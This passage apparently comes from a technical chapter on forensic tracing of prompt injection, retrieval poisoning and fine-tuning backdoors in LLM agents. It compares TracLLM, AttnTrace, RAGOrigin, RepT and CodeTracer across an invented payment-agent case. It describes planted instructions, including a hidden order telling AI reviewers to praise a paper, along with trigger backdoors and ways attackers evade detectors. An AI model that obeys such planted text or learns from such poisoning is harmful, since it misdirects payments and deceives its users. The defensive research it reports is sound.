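TracLLM reduces this computation by scoring groups of texts and discarding most groups early. For a prompt with 200 passages and a target of five suspects, the software halves the prompt repeatedly until it has more than five groups, which happens at eight groups of 25. It scores each group as a unit, keeps the five with the highest scores and halves those. The next round has ten groups of 12 or 13 passages, and after at most six rounds the five remaining groups contain one passage each.

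Two adjustments make TracLLM more accurate. A text's contribution often shows up only when its partner is already in the prompt, so TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the rises measured for each text. It also calculates the remove-one and keep-one scores and uses the highest of the three scores. Wang and colleagues proved that with exact Shapley values, TracLLM finds every responsible text in both situations in the table above, as long as the list of suspects is long enough to hold them all.

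*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the replays. When a language model produces a word, it combines information from earlier words, and attention weights set how much each earlier word counts. AttnTrace feeds the prompt and the recorded output through a model and reads off these weights. A plain average of the weights in each passage is unreliable for two reasons. Most words in a passage carry only noise, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights. Attention also spreads across planted passages when several lead to the same output, so AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the passages, repeats this 30 times with a new sample each time, and averages the results. Each planted passage stands out more when the sample contains fewer of them.

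The table compares the methods on long documents with an instruction planted five times, and on sets of 50 texts retrieved from a database where an attacker had planted five false texts. Each method flagged five passages as suspect.

| Method | Long documents: suspects that were planted | Time | Retrieved texts: suspects that were planted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-one replay | 17–21% | 3–8 minutes | 24–34% | 19–33 seconds |
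| Keep-one replay | 94–98% | 4–5 seconds | 74–87% | 2 seconds |
| Shapley, few sampled orders | 68–79% | 7–17 minutes | 71–82% | 108–152 seconds |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 6–11 minutes | 78–89% | 96–144 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 seconds | 89–96% | 6–9 seconds |

These percentages depend on the attacker having planted five texts. TracLLM and AttnTrace return a fixed number of suspect texts, regardless of how many were planted. When the attacker planted the instruction only once, TracLLM found 93% of the contaminated passages, but 76% of the passages it returned were clean. A list of five suspect texts is therefore a reason to replay the run without each of them, alone and in combination. An investigator should not present the list as five findings. If the attacker planted more than five texts, the investigator can remove the first five suspect texts, check whether the bad output persists,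 and search again.

The methods also work on material other than documents. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on an agent that handles health records and reads 50 entries from its memory before acting, three of them planted by attackers. TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted entries, and removing the entries it flagged cut the attacks' success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%. Tool replies in a payment agent's prompt are the same kind of text.

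AttnTrace needs a model's internal weights, which providers of closed models don't release. Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to analyse outputs from GPT-5 and still found 92% to 97% of the planted texts. In another trial, they had GPT-4o mini review a research paper containing a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to praise it, and the review strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace analysed the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction highest. In a dispute, the other side could object that such a result describes how Llama processes the text, when a different model made the decision. A replay on the original model would answer that objection, if the provider still offers the model.

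Instructions in planted text can mislead a strong model that is asked which passages led to an output. When the planted texts contained false facts without such instructions, 77% to 88% of GPT-4o's citations were correct. The share fell to between 37% and 55% when the texts also contained an instruction aimed at the citing model. TracLLM and AttnTrace are harder to mislead this way because they don't rely on asking a model which passages led to the output.

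Attackers can also try to evade AttnTrace. Wang and colleagues optimised planted texts to receive little of the model's attention while still producing the attacker's output. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every attack that succeeded. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces was more effective at evading it. When AttnTrace flagged five texts, it found 77% to 87% of the pieces. When it flagged ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the flagged texts were not planted.

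PromptLocate uses a detector such as DataSentinel to mark the exact words of an injected instruction, so it is not designed to find false facts that come without one. Wang and colleagues found that on long documents, 93% of the words and word fragments it marked were clean. They suspect this is because the detector was trained on short texts. PromptLocate may be more useful when another method has already picked out a single passage for it to search.

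### Searching the whole knowledge database

Searching the prompt is not always enough. The company may have lost it, and an attacker may have planted more texts than the system retrieved. If investigators delete only the retrieved texts, the system can later retrieve the remaining ones and make the same error.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which looks for planted texts by repeating the retrieval. It fetches the texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one could have led to the wrong answer. It sets aside the texts the model flags, fetches replacements, and stops when all the top texts have passed. This method is vulnerable because the judging model reads the attacker's text. In later tests by a largely overlapping team, RAGForensics missed at most 1% of planted texts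 in attacks that insert a false answer. In attacks that make the system refuse to answer, it missed between 54% and 87%, because instructions in the planted texts misled the judging model.

RAGOrigin, a three-step method introduced in the same later tests, needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the database. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model or the retrieval software.

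1. **Collect candidates.** Rank all texts by similarity to the question and divide the ranking into blocks of K, where K is the number of texts that the system normally retrieves. Give the first block to the model with the question and have another model judge whether the answer matches the bad one. Continue down the ranking and stop when half of the blocks tested so far no longer reproduce the bad answer. Every text in the tested blocks is a candidate.
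2. **Score them.** Embedding similarity measures how close a text is to the question according to the retrieval software. Semantic correlation is how well a small open model can predict the words of the question after reading the text. Generation influence is how well that model can predict the bad answer after reading the text and the question. The last two are average log probabilities, which are negative numbers closer to zero when the prediction is better.
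3. **Split them.** The three scores have different scales, so the software standardises each one: it subtracts the candidates' mean and divides by their standard deviation. It averages the three results for each text and then divides the texts into two clusters by that average. The cluster with the higher scores is the suspected planted material.

Suppose K is 5 and an attacker has planted five texts that rank first for a question about one supplier's account. The first block reproduces the wrong account number. The second block holds only genuine texts and does not reproduce it. Because one of the two blocks has failed, the search stops with ten candidates. If the attacker had planted ten texts, the first two blocks would reproduce the number and the next two would not, so the search would stop with 20 candidates. The number of candidates grows with the size of the attack, and the investigator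 doesn't have to guess it beforehand.

Here are invented scores for three of the ten candidates. For all ten, we assume a mean and standard deviation of 0.80 and 0.04 for similarity, −2.0 and 0.5 for correlation, and −3.0 and 2.0 for influence. Standardised values are in brackets.

| Text | Embedding similarity | Semantic correlation | Generation influence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, ranked 1st | 0.86 (+1.5) | −1.4 (+1.2) | −1.2 (+0.9) | +1.2 |
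| Planted, ranked 5th | 0.82 (+0.5) | −1.5 (+1.0) | −0.8 (+1.1) | +0.9 |
| Genuine, ranked 6th | 0.80 (0.0) | −2.3 (−0.6) | −4.8 (−0.9) | −0.5 |

The fifth- and sixth-ranked texts have nearly equal similarity scores, so someone using that score alone could easily confuse them. The genuine text is much worse at predicting the false account number, and their averages are far apart.

### How well RAGOrigin performed

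Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets with fifteen attacks. Five of the datasets were standard question sets whose databases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The sixth merged three of those databases into one of 16.7 million texts, and the seventh consisted of open-ended questions with long answers. For each combination of dataset and attack in the main tests, the team collected 100 wrong answers that the attack had caused. The table shows the range of results across nine attacks on one dataset, Natural Questions.

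| Method | Basis for suspicion | Innocent texts flagged | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Unnatural wording | 0% | 100% |
| RobustRAG, adapted | The text alone gives an answer that shares keywords with the bad one | 0–47% | 0–29% |
| ContextCite | Effect of removing random sets of texts | 24–36% | 24–36% |
| RAGForensics | A language model's judgement | 0–5% | 0–80% |
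| RAGOrigin | Three combined scores | 0–3% | 0% |

On all five standard datasets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of innocent texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. The error rates were about the same with 16.7 million texts. A search took about two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent. RAGOrigin needs to collect candidates beyond the first five texts, because a version that looked only at those five missed up to 80% of the planted texts.

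The database may change between the error and the investigation. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding ten relevant texts for each question after the bad answer, and RAGOrigin's error rates stayed within 3%. That helps if a company copies its wiki a week late, but not if the attacker has deleted the planted page in the meantime, because RAGOrigin searches only the texts still in the database.

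RAGOrigin also remained accurate when there were several attackers at once. When five attacks planted texts supporting the same false answer to the same question, it flagged 1% of innocent texts and missed none of the planted ones. It was about as accurate when attackers wanted different answers to the same question or targeted different questions. But RAGOrigin sorts texts into only two clusters, suspected and innocent, so it would not separate the planted texts by attacker. An investigator who assumed that they had a common author could blame one person for all of them.

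Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who designed texts with full knowledge of RAGOrigin. On Natural Questions, they combined each of three such strategies with all nine attacks. RAGOrigin still missed 0% of planted texts, and the share of innocent texts it flagged rose to at most 4%. When an insider deleted the genuine texts with the right answer, RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of planted texts.

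Studies disagree on how well RAGOrigin finds planted texts that work only in combination. Zhang and colleagues found that it missed at most 2% of the texts in attacks that needed two together, but Wang and colleagues found that it performed poorly when an attack needed four. The results probably differ because both texts in the first test closely resembled the question, while the second test scattered its pieces through long documents. The resemblance made two of RAGOrigin's three scores high even though neither text could produce the answer alone. RAGOrigin measures each text's influence separately, so it has the same weakness as keep-one replay when the pieces don't resemble the question.

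An investigator should expect worse error rates than these tests found, for two reasons. About half of the candidates in each search were planted, so even a method with a few percent of false positives was nearly always right when it flagged a text. The tests also planted several texts per question (five in the main tests and between 5 and 50 in another), while the payment case may involve one altered page among many genuine ones.

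The clustering step also splits the candidates into two clusters whether or not there was an attack. After an ordinary error, the higher-scoring cluster would contain the texts most relevant to the question. RAGOrigin can therefore find the planted texts in an attack, but it can't show that an attack happened.

### Why influence does not prove tampering

Replay, attention and RAGOrigin's scores all measure how much a text influenced an output, but a legitimate text can have as much influence as a planted one. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can mislead a security system. They studied a signal that some guardrails use to stop attacks while an agent is running. The guardrail removes the user's request and the outside texts in turn to measure how much each supports the agent's next action. The action looks more like an attack when more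 of that support comes from outside texts. The original code was unavailable, so they rebuilt the signal from its published description.

Their main example is close to the payment case. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number in the tool's reply has to influence the transfer, or the agent couldn't make it. The user still chose the recipient, and the transfer is what the user wanted.

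Ahad and colleagues built 24 sets of matched cases like this. In one version the user supplied the number, and in another the tool supplied the same number. The action was identical and equally authorised. In all 24 sets, moving the number to the tool's reply made the action look more like an attack, whether Llama or Gemma did the scoring. The average shift was 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. They then changed the recipient to someone the user had never mentioned, as a real attack would. This moved the score by another 0.53 points on average with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, about half the effect of the harmless change in where the number came from.

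No cutoff on the score solved the problem. A cutoff lenient enough to pass every authorised action caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to reason about the content of the influential text. It separated the two kinds of action usefully when the outside text agreed with the user's request, flagging 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions.

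Ahad and colleagues constructed the cases themselves, and there were only 24. A guardrail also has to decide within seconds, while an investigator can check edit histories and telephone the supplier. But forensic replay also relies on removing a text and observing how the output changes, so investigators could make the same mistake. An expert might testify that the wiki page "drove" the payment, and a judge might take that as evidence of an attack, even though every correct payment that relied on the wiki would give the same result. Ahad and colleagues' comparison suggests a simple control, which is to run the same replay on an earlier payment that went to the right account. If the page had as much influence on that payment, its influence on the disputed one is not evidence of tampering.

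Investigators have to look elsewhere for evidence of tampering. They need to check whether the page's content was false, either against a signed contract or with the supplier. They also need to know whether the agent was supposed to rely on the page for bank details. If company policy made the wiki the official source, the agent was right to use it, and investigators need to find out who changed the number. If the details were supposed to come only from the lookup service, an instruction on the page to use a different account is suspicious even before anyone checks the number.

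### Replaying the payment with and without the wiki page

The company in the payment case logged the complete prompt, so it can start by replaying it. Investigators disconnect the payment tool, give the agent the recorded request, wiki passage and lookup reply, and note which account it tries to pay. The first reruns should leave these inputs unchanged, to check whether the error recurs. It did not recur in Yun and colleagues' one test.

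Cutting the wiki passage out completely is a poor test. If the page is the agent's only source for the account number, the agent can't pay anyone without it, and the page will look responsible whether its content was true or false. It is better to replace the passage with the version from before the last edit, leaving everything else the same. The lookup reply needs the same treatment, because the two sources may work together or duplicate each other. That makes four combinations. In this invented example, the investigators ran each one 50 times:

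| Wiki passage | Lookup reply | Runs that chose the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| As logged | As logged | 46 of 50 |
| Earlier version | As logged | 2 of 50 |
| As logged | Corrected | 45 of 50 |
| Earlier version | Corrected | 0 of 50 |

The current wiki passage causes the error almost regardless of what the lookup service returns. If only the first row were high, the error would have required both texts. If the first three rows were high, either text alone would have been enough. If all four were high, neither source would explain the payment, and the remaining possible causes would be the clerk's request and the fine-tuning data.

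Investigators need more runs when the error is rare. Suppose the agent chose the wrong account in 3 of 50 unchanged runs and in none of 50 runs with the earlier passage. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four, so it would not be evidence that the page caused the error. The investigators would need several hundred runs of each kind.

If the result is as clear as the one in the table, they can narrow the search within the page by restoring the changed sentences one at a time, then in pairs. They should work from the raw page, since the responsible sentence may be invisible on screen. They should also search the rest of the wiki for texts that produce the same account number, in case the attacker planted more than one. Once they know which sentence caused the money to go to the wrong account, they can check the page's edit history for the login that added it.

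## Tracing a learned behaviour back to fine-tuning data

Suppose the agent in the payment case had still chosen the wrong account in replays that used the earlier wiki passage and a corrected lookup reply. If the clerk's request did not contain that account number either, the next place to look would be the 4,000 invoices in the fine-tuning data.

When the agent made the payment, it could draw on those invoices only through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, software measures the model's error on a few examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. One invoice may shift millions of weights by tiny amounts, later invoices shift the same weights again, and the finished model contains no record of which invoice changed which weight.

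Poisoned examples also tend to contribute little individually, because attacks rely on a critical mass of them (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022, *Poison Forensics*). Removing one bad invoice and retraining would therefore probably change nothing, and 4,000 invoices have too many combinations to test them all.

### Clustering and unlearning

Shan and colleagues built the first tool for this problem. It requires the model, the training data, the training procedure, and the input that produced the wrong output. The tool groups training examples by their effect on the weights, then "unlearns" one group at a time by adjusting the weights to approximate a model trained without it. If this does not affect the wrong output, the tool rules out that group as a cause. It repeats the process with the remaining examples until it can rule out no more.

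In tests on image and malware classifiers with six types of attack, more than 98% of the examples the tool flagged were really poisoned (precision). The tool found about 97% of the poisoned examples (recall).

Later work found two weaknesses in the tool. Unlearning is a form of remove-one replay, so it fails when there are duplicates. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) showed that if two suppliers hold copies of the same poisoned examples, even perfectly unlearning one supplier's data leaves the behaviour in place, and both suppliers look innocent. The tool also missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files when Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested it on code-completion language models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. They attribute this to the attackers' disguises, which kept the poisoned code from forming a separate group.

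### Influence functions and gradient similarity

An influence function estimates how much a training example contributed to an output, without retraining the model:

influence = g_bad · H⁻¹ · g_train

- **g_train** is the gradient for the training example. It is a list with one number per weight, showing how the model's error on that example would change if the weight increased slightly.
- **g_bad** is the same list for the disputed prompt and its bad output.
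- **H** is the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the importance of directions in which the error rises steeply.

A high score means training on the example probably made the bad output more likely. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so software has to approximate it. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a small image model, precision and recall stayed below 69%. On a larger image dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

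Gradient similarity leaves out H and only asks whether the two gradients point the same way. The version that Rose and colleagues build on is:

score = sum over checkpoints t of η_t × cos(g_train, g_bad)

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and software recalculates both gradients at each checkpoint. The learning rate η_t is the size of the training steps at that checkpoint. The cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

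Dividing by the lengths matters. For example, in a hypothetical model with only two weights, the bad output's gradient might be (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned invoice | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.00 |
| Clean invoice | (8, −1) | 20 | 0.50 |

Training on the poisoned invoice moves the model in exactly the direction that makes the bad output more likely. The clean invoice has a higher dot product only because its gradient is eight times as long.

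Rose and colleagues use this score to rank suppliers instead of single examples, which addresses the question about the contractor. For each supplier, they average only the highest-scoring examples (32 worked well for several attacks), because an average over thousands would hide a few poisoned ones. To set a cutoff, they trained clean models, scored the ordinary errors those models made, and chose a level that the scores for such errors would exceed only 0.1% of the time. Few other studies have a similar safeguard against blaming someone for an ordinary error.

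The tests mainly used image classifiers with ten data suppliers, of whom one to four were malicious. Against a simple backdoor, the method flagged at least 95% of the malicious suppliers and at most 0.02% of the innocent ones. Clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a correct label and only slightly altered content, were much harder to trace. Against one such attack, the method flagged the malicious supplier in half of the tests that had only one, and flagged none when four shared the poison. Yet the highest-scoring supplier was malicious every time. A ranking can therefore point to the right supplier when the evidence is too weak for an accusation, but some supplier will also rank first when the cause was an innocent error.

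In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a tracing method for federated learning, in which participants keep their data and share only model updates.

### Representation-gradient tracing

The gradients of a large language model have billions of entries, and the effect of one example is spread thinly across them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) introduces RepT, a method that uses the model's internal representations instead. Each layer of the model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a list of a few thousand numbers. RepT takes two such lists from one layer. The first is the representation of the last word of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The second is a gradient at the first word of the answer, which indicates how the representation would have to change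 to produce that answer. RepT joins the two into a signature for each training example and for the bad output, then ranks the examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad output.

An investigator needs the fine-tuned model's weights, the fine-tuning data, and a prompt that triggers the behaviour, together with the answer.

For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers and poisoned 5% of them by putting the letters "TY" in front of the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights learned the backdoor, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. The table shows what percentage of the highest-ranked examples were actually poisoned, compared with the 5% that picking at random would give.

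| Method | Top 10 | Top 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.7–5.3% | 4.2–5.8% |
| TracIn (gradient dot products) | 2.5–6.0% | 5.0–6.5% |
| LESS (gradient cosines, with stabilised training gradients) | 5.6–24.2% | 4.9–7.7% |
| RepT | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |

On the longer list, the gradient methods were hardly better than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones, differing only in a two-letter prefix and the tone of the answer. They also found that examples with short answers have larger gradients, so ranking by dot product favours short examples whatever they contain. The gradient methods did better when the poisoned examples were more obviously different. With 250 openly harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones, 90% to 98% of LESS's top ten were harmful, although this fell to between 24% and 29% in the top 250.

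A third test, which is closer to the case of a false account number, used 900 clean examples and 100 that contained a factual error, such as "Na" as the chemical symbol for silver. Between 88% and 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest contained the error, compared with 34% to 53% for the best gradient method on each model and error. RepT can also score single words. In one training example it marked "Na" as the source of the error, so on an invoice it might mark the account number.

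RepT took 22 minutes to trace harmful examples in a model with 7 billion weights and five hours in one with 70 billion. However, it only ranks examples and doesn't set a cutoff between poisoned and clean ones. The top 250 were nearly all poisoned because the data contained 250 poisoned examples. If only 10 of the 4,000 invoices were poisoned, the top 250 would include at least 240 clean ones.

### CodeTracer

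The company in the payment case may have the invoices but not the model's weights. CodeTracer, a three-step method Gao and colleagues developed for code-completion models, needs only the fine-tuning data and one bad completion with its prompt.

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in the completion and lists disguises that the same behaviour could take.
2. A second model, which converts code into lists of numbers, compares the unsafe snippet with every function in the fine-tuning data. It keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
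3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The main tests used 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones, a far smaller share than in the RepT tests. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, down from between 17% and 89%.

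Gao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimals, but CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. Where there were only 20 poisoned files, between about 56% and 78% of the flagged files were clean. Losing 72 good files out of 80,000 hardly matters to an engineer cleaning a dataset, but an investigator relying on the same flags could make 72 false accusations.

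The methods for searching retrieved documents worked poorly on training data. RAGOrigin missed between 46% and 94% of the poisoned files, and TracLLM missed between 58% and 99%. CodeTracer missed at most 5%, even when attackers knew how it worked. Some of these attackers padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, and others added comments telling the AI reader not to analyse them.

CodeTracer relies on the training file containing the same behaviour as the bad output. That is likely for a false account number, but not for every learned behaviour.

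### Bad behaviour from harmless-looking data

A model can learn harmful behaviour from examples that don't show that behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could connect this advice to the insecure code. It compared the gradients of two models' harmful answers with those of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code that were otherwise similar.

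The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

Even with the better AUC of 0.865, the method would not identify individual poisoned invoices. If 10 of the 4,000 invoices were poisoned, an average of about 540 clean ones (13.5% of 3,990) would still rank above each poisoned one.

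The investigator also needs the weights of the exact model that gave the harmful answers. When the test used versions of the same models from before the insecure-code training, the AUC fell to 0.431 and 0.552. When the fine-tuned Qwen model analysed Mistral's harmful answers, it fell to 0.247, worse than chance. Substituting an open model for a closed one worked for tracing retrieved texts, but it could mislead an investigator here.

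Reddy and colleagues also used gradients to filter a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They left out the inverse Hessian because they needed only a ranking, and calculated gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers. This let them process the whole dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and fine-tuned several models on the rest.

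The safety test was an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. It succeeded 37% of the time on one Qwen model, compared with 47.7% when that model was trained on the full dataset. Removing a fifth of the data with a language model as judge barely lowered the rate, to 47.3%. The analysis of what the removed examples had in common, such as failed attempts to run a program, is only suggestive, as the paper acknowledges.

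### Where the tests differ from a real case

All these tests start with an output that the attack produced, and the prompt usually contains the trigger. An investigator who doesn't know what the trigger is can still run the tests, because they use the whole prompt, but it must be the exact prompt from the log. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is the grammatical structure of a sentence, so even a faithful paraphrase could lose it.

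The number of poisoned examples may also be very small. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the number needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so the poisoned share of a large dataset could be far below the 5% in the RepT backdoor test.

An attacker could also delete examples, an attack that Fendley and colleagues consider understudied. If a supplier moved to a new bank and someone removed every invoice showing its new account, the agent might keep paying the old one. None of these tracing methods would find a corrupted invoice, because the remaining invoices would all be genuine. Investigators would have to compare the dataset with an independent list of what it should contain.

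### Proofs of training data and training steps

So far, we have assumed the model learned only from the declared data. But the firm that fine-tuned it might have used other data, or an employee might have secretly added examples. A proof of training data lets an outsider check whether the model was trained on the declared data alone. In the earlier designs, the trainer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and an auditor repeats segments of the training to see whether each one reproduces the next checkpoint. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) argue that this takes too much computation for large language models and is not sensitive enough to detect backdoors, which may change the weights only slightly.

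Their alternative, proof of training steps, checks one step at a time. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights. The trainer performs a step and reports the new weights, the settings, and the examples it used. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or layers, then accepts the trainer's result if

‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖ < ε

W stands for the weights of the repeated layers, and the double bars mean the distance between the two versions. The threshold ε comes from repeated honest runs, which differ slightly by chance.

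Seddik and colleagues tested four small models whose trainers falsely claimed to have used clean data. For most of the models, checking only the last layer revealed the deception when about 10% of the examples in a training step were poisoned. One Llama model required 50%, although checking a few more layers made the method more sensitive. In the best case, checking a training step took a third as long as performing it.

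The models had at most about 1.5 billion weights, and the trainer and auditor needed identical hardware. The check is also poorly suited to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added components and leaves the layers the check examines unchanged. Accuracy fell when the auditor covered several steps at once, so someone must save the weights at every step to be checked. Few companies will have arranged this before an incident.

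More importantly, the proof only shows that the trainer used the declared data. If the contractor's invoices already contained a false account number and the trainer declared them honestly, every step would still pass. Signed or watermarked datasets may help show who supplied the data, but they don't guarantee that its content is true either.

### Testing the contractor's fifth of the invoices

Before using any of these methods, the company should search the 4,000 invoices for the wrong account number. A bank account number of about twenty characters is too long for the agent to have produced by chance. If the number was in neither the prompt nor the agent's stored memory, it was almost certainly in the training data. The search should include disguised forms of the number, because some of the attacks that Gao and colleagues tested encoded the telltale words or assembled them from single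 characters.

Suppose the number appears on 12 of the contractor's 800 invoices and nowhere else. Those 12 are the most likely source of the error, but the search does not show that they caused the payment. A quick first test is to give the same prompt to the model from before fine-tuning. If that version also picks the wrong account, the invoices are not needed to explain the error.

If it does not, the company can retrain. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents is usually cheap, so an investigator can often run this direct test, which is impractical for a model's original training. If a provider hosts the model, the company will need the provider's cooperation and the same starting model.

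Reddy and colleagues' filtering experiment is a useful template because they also removed 20% of the data. They trained each version three times with different random settings, and included a version with a random 20% removed. This control is needed because losing a fifth of the data can change a model for reasons unrelated to poisoning. When they removed 40% of the examples from one model's training data instead of 20%, the safety gain disappeared, and the attack succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 38% for the full dataset.

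In this invented example, the investigators train five models on each version of the data and replay the disputed payment 50 times with each. The wiki passage and the lookup reply both contain the correct account number.

| Fine-tuning data | Runs that chose the wrong account, for each of the five models |
|---|---|
| All 4,000 invoices | 47, 44, 48, 41, 46 |
| Without the contractor's 800 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
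| Without 800 random invoices from other sources | 45, 46, 43, 47, 40 |
| All 4,000, with the number corrected on the 12 suspects | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first row shows that the declared data are enough to reproduce the error. If the models trained on them had behaved correctly, the investigators would have to consider whether the deployed model had learned from other data or whether their retraining differed too much from the original. The second and third rows show that the error depends on the contractor's share of the data, not on the size of the dataset. The last row narrows the cause to the account number on the 12 invoices. It is also the fairest comparison, because the model is still trained on everything else the contractor supplied.

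The number of trained models matters more than the number of replays, because all 50 replays of one model share the same random effects of its training run. Even if the contractor's data made no difference, and the investigators had trained only three models with it and three without, the three trained with it would have the three highest error counts one time in 20. With five of each, the five trained with it would have the five highest counts one time in 252.

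Even if the error had persisted without the contractor's 800 invoices, that would not have cleared the contractor. Another source might have supplied the same false number, as in the duplicate problem that Rose and colleagues identified. The investigators should therefore also train a model with the contractor's invoices but none of the other suspect ones, and see whether the error appears.

Retraining can show which invoices caused the agent to learn the wrong account number, but not when that number was entered on them. Hashes taken on arrival would show whether anyone altered the 12 invoices after the contractor delivered them.

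## Linking the corrupted item to the account that supplied it

Traceback and replay lead investigators to an item, such as one sentence on a wiki page or 12 invoices in a folder. To link the item to an account, they need its provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who changed it and when. The account may be a login, a signing key or a customer number. The records that lead to the account depend on the item's source.

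| Source of the item | Records that lead to an account | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | Edit history, login and access logs | The company |
| Public wiki | Public revisions, private login data | The wiki's operator |
| Web page | Archive copies, server logs, domain registration | Archives, the web host, the domain registrar |
| Code or tool package | Code changes, upload records, build records | The code host and the package registry |
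| Purchased training data | Delivery batches, annotator numbers | The company and the supplier |

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out a general model from the web standards body W3C for recording such histories. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. An activity uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's activity. In the payment case, a version of the wiki page is an entity, the edit that produced it is an activity, and the employee whose account made the edit is recorded as the agent.

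The model also covers delegation, where one agent acts on behalf of another. This matters when a company lets AI agents edit its wiki. If the account behind an edit belongs to an AI agent, investigators need that agent's log to find out who gave it the task and what it had read.

Moreau and Missier distinguish using one thing while making another from copying or adapting it. A painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and an employee may have a fraudulent email open while editing the wiki without taking anything from it. Finding the same false account number in the email and the wiki would be much better evidence that the wiki entry came from the email. PROV only provides a format for recording an item's history, so a record can be correctly formatted and still be false.

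### Web pages and public wikis

A public wiki usually shows which account made each revision and when. The wiki's operator may also store the network address behind the edit, but often not for long. Wikipedia keeps this data for about three months.

An ordinary web page has no public edit history, but web archives may have dated copies. If a copy from 1 March shows the right account number and a copy from 9 March shows the wrong one, the change probably happened in between, and the host's logs for those days may show which login was used to make it.

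Investigators also need to know who controlled the domain when the AI system read the page, since control may have changed. When a registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and inherit its links and reputation. Datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content are especially exposed, because every new download fetches whatever the current owner serves. Someone who buys the lapsed domain behind a developer's email address can also receive the developer's password resets and take over the account. The Python Package Index, a public repository of Python software, now checks for expired domains to prevent this (PyPI, 2025).

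A domain's public registration records often omit the owner's name. Changes in the registration, the name servers or the site's security certificates can still indicate when control passed to someone else. The registrar has the customer's account and payment details, but will usually want a legal order before releasing them.

A server can also recognise an AI agent by its software name or network address, send it a false account number, and send everyone else the right one. An archive copy showing the right number therefore doesn't prove that the site sent that number to the agent. The company's saved copy of what its agent received is better evidence, but the site's owner can deny having sent it.

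HTTPS, the encryption that protects web connections, does not settle that dispute. Both ends of the connection share the keys that protect the data, so the company could have fabricated an equally convincing record. A reply digitally signed with the service's secret key avoids this problem, because the company does not have that key.

### Code and tool packages

An attacker could have altered the program that queries the lookup service, rather than the service's replies. Developers save changes to code as commits, each with an author's name. In Git, the most common version control system, the committer can enter any name as the author, so investigators should ask the code host which account uploaded the commit.

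Signed commits are harder to fake, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found them in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.

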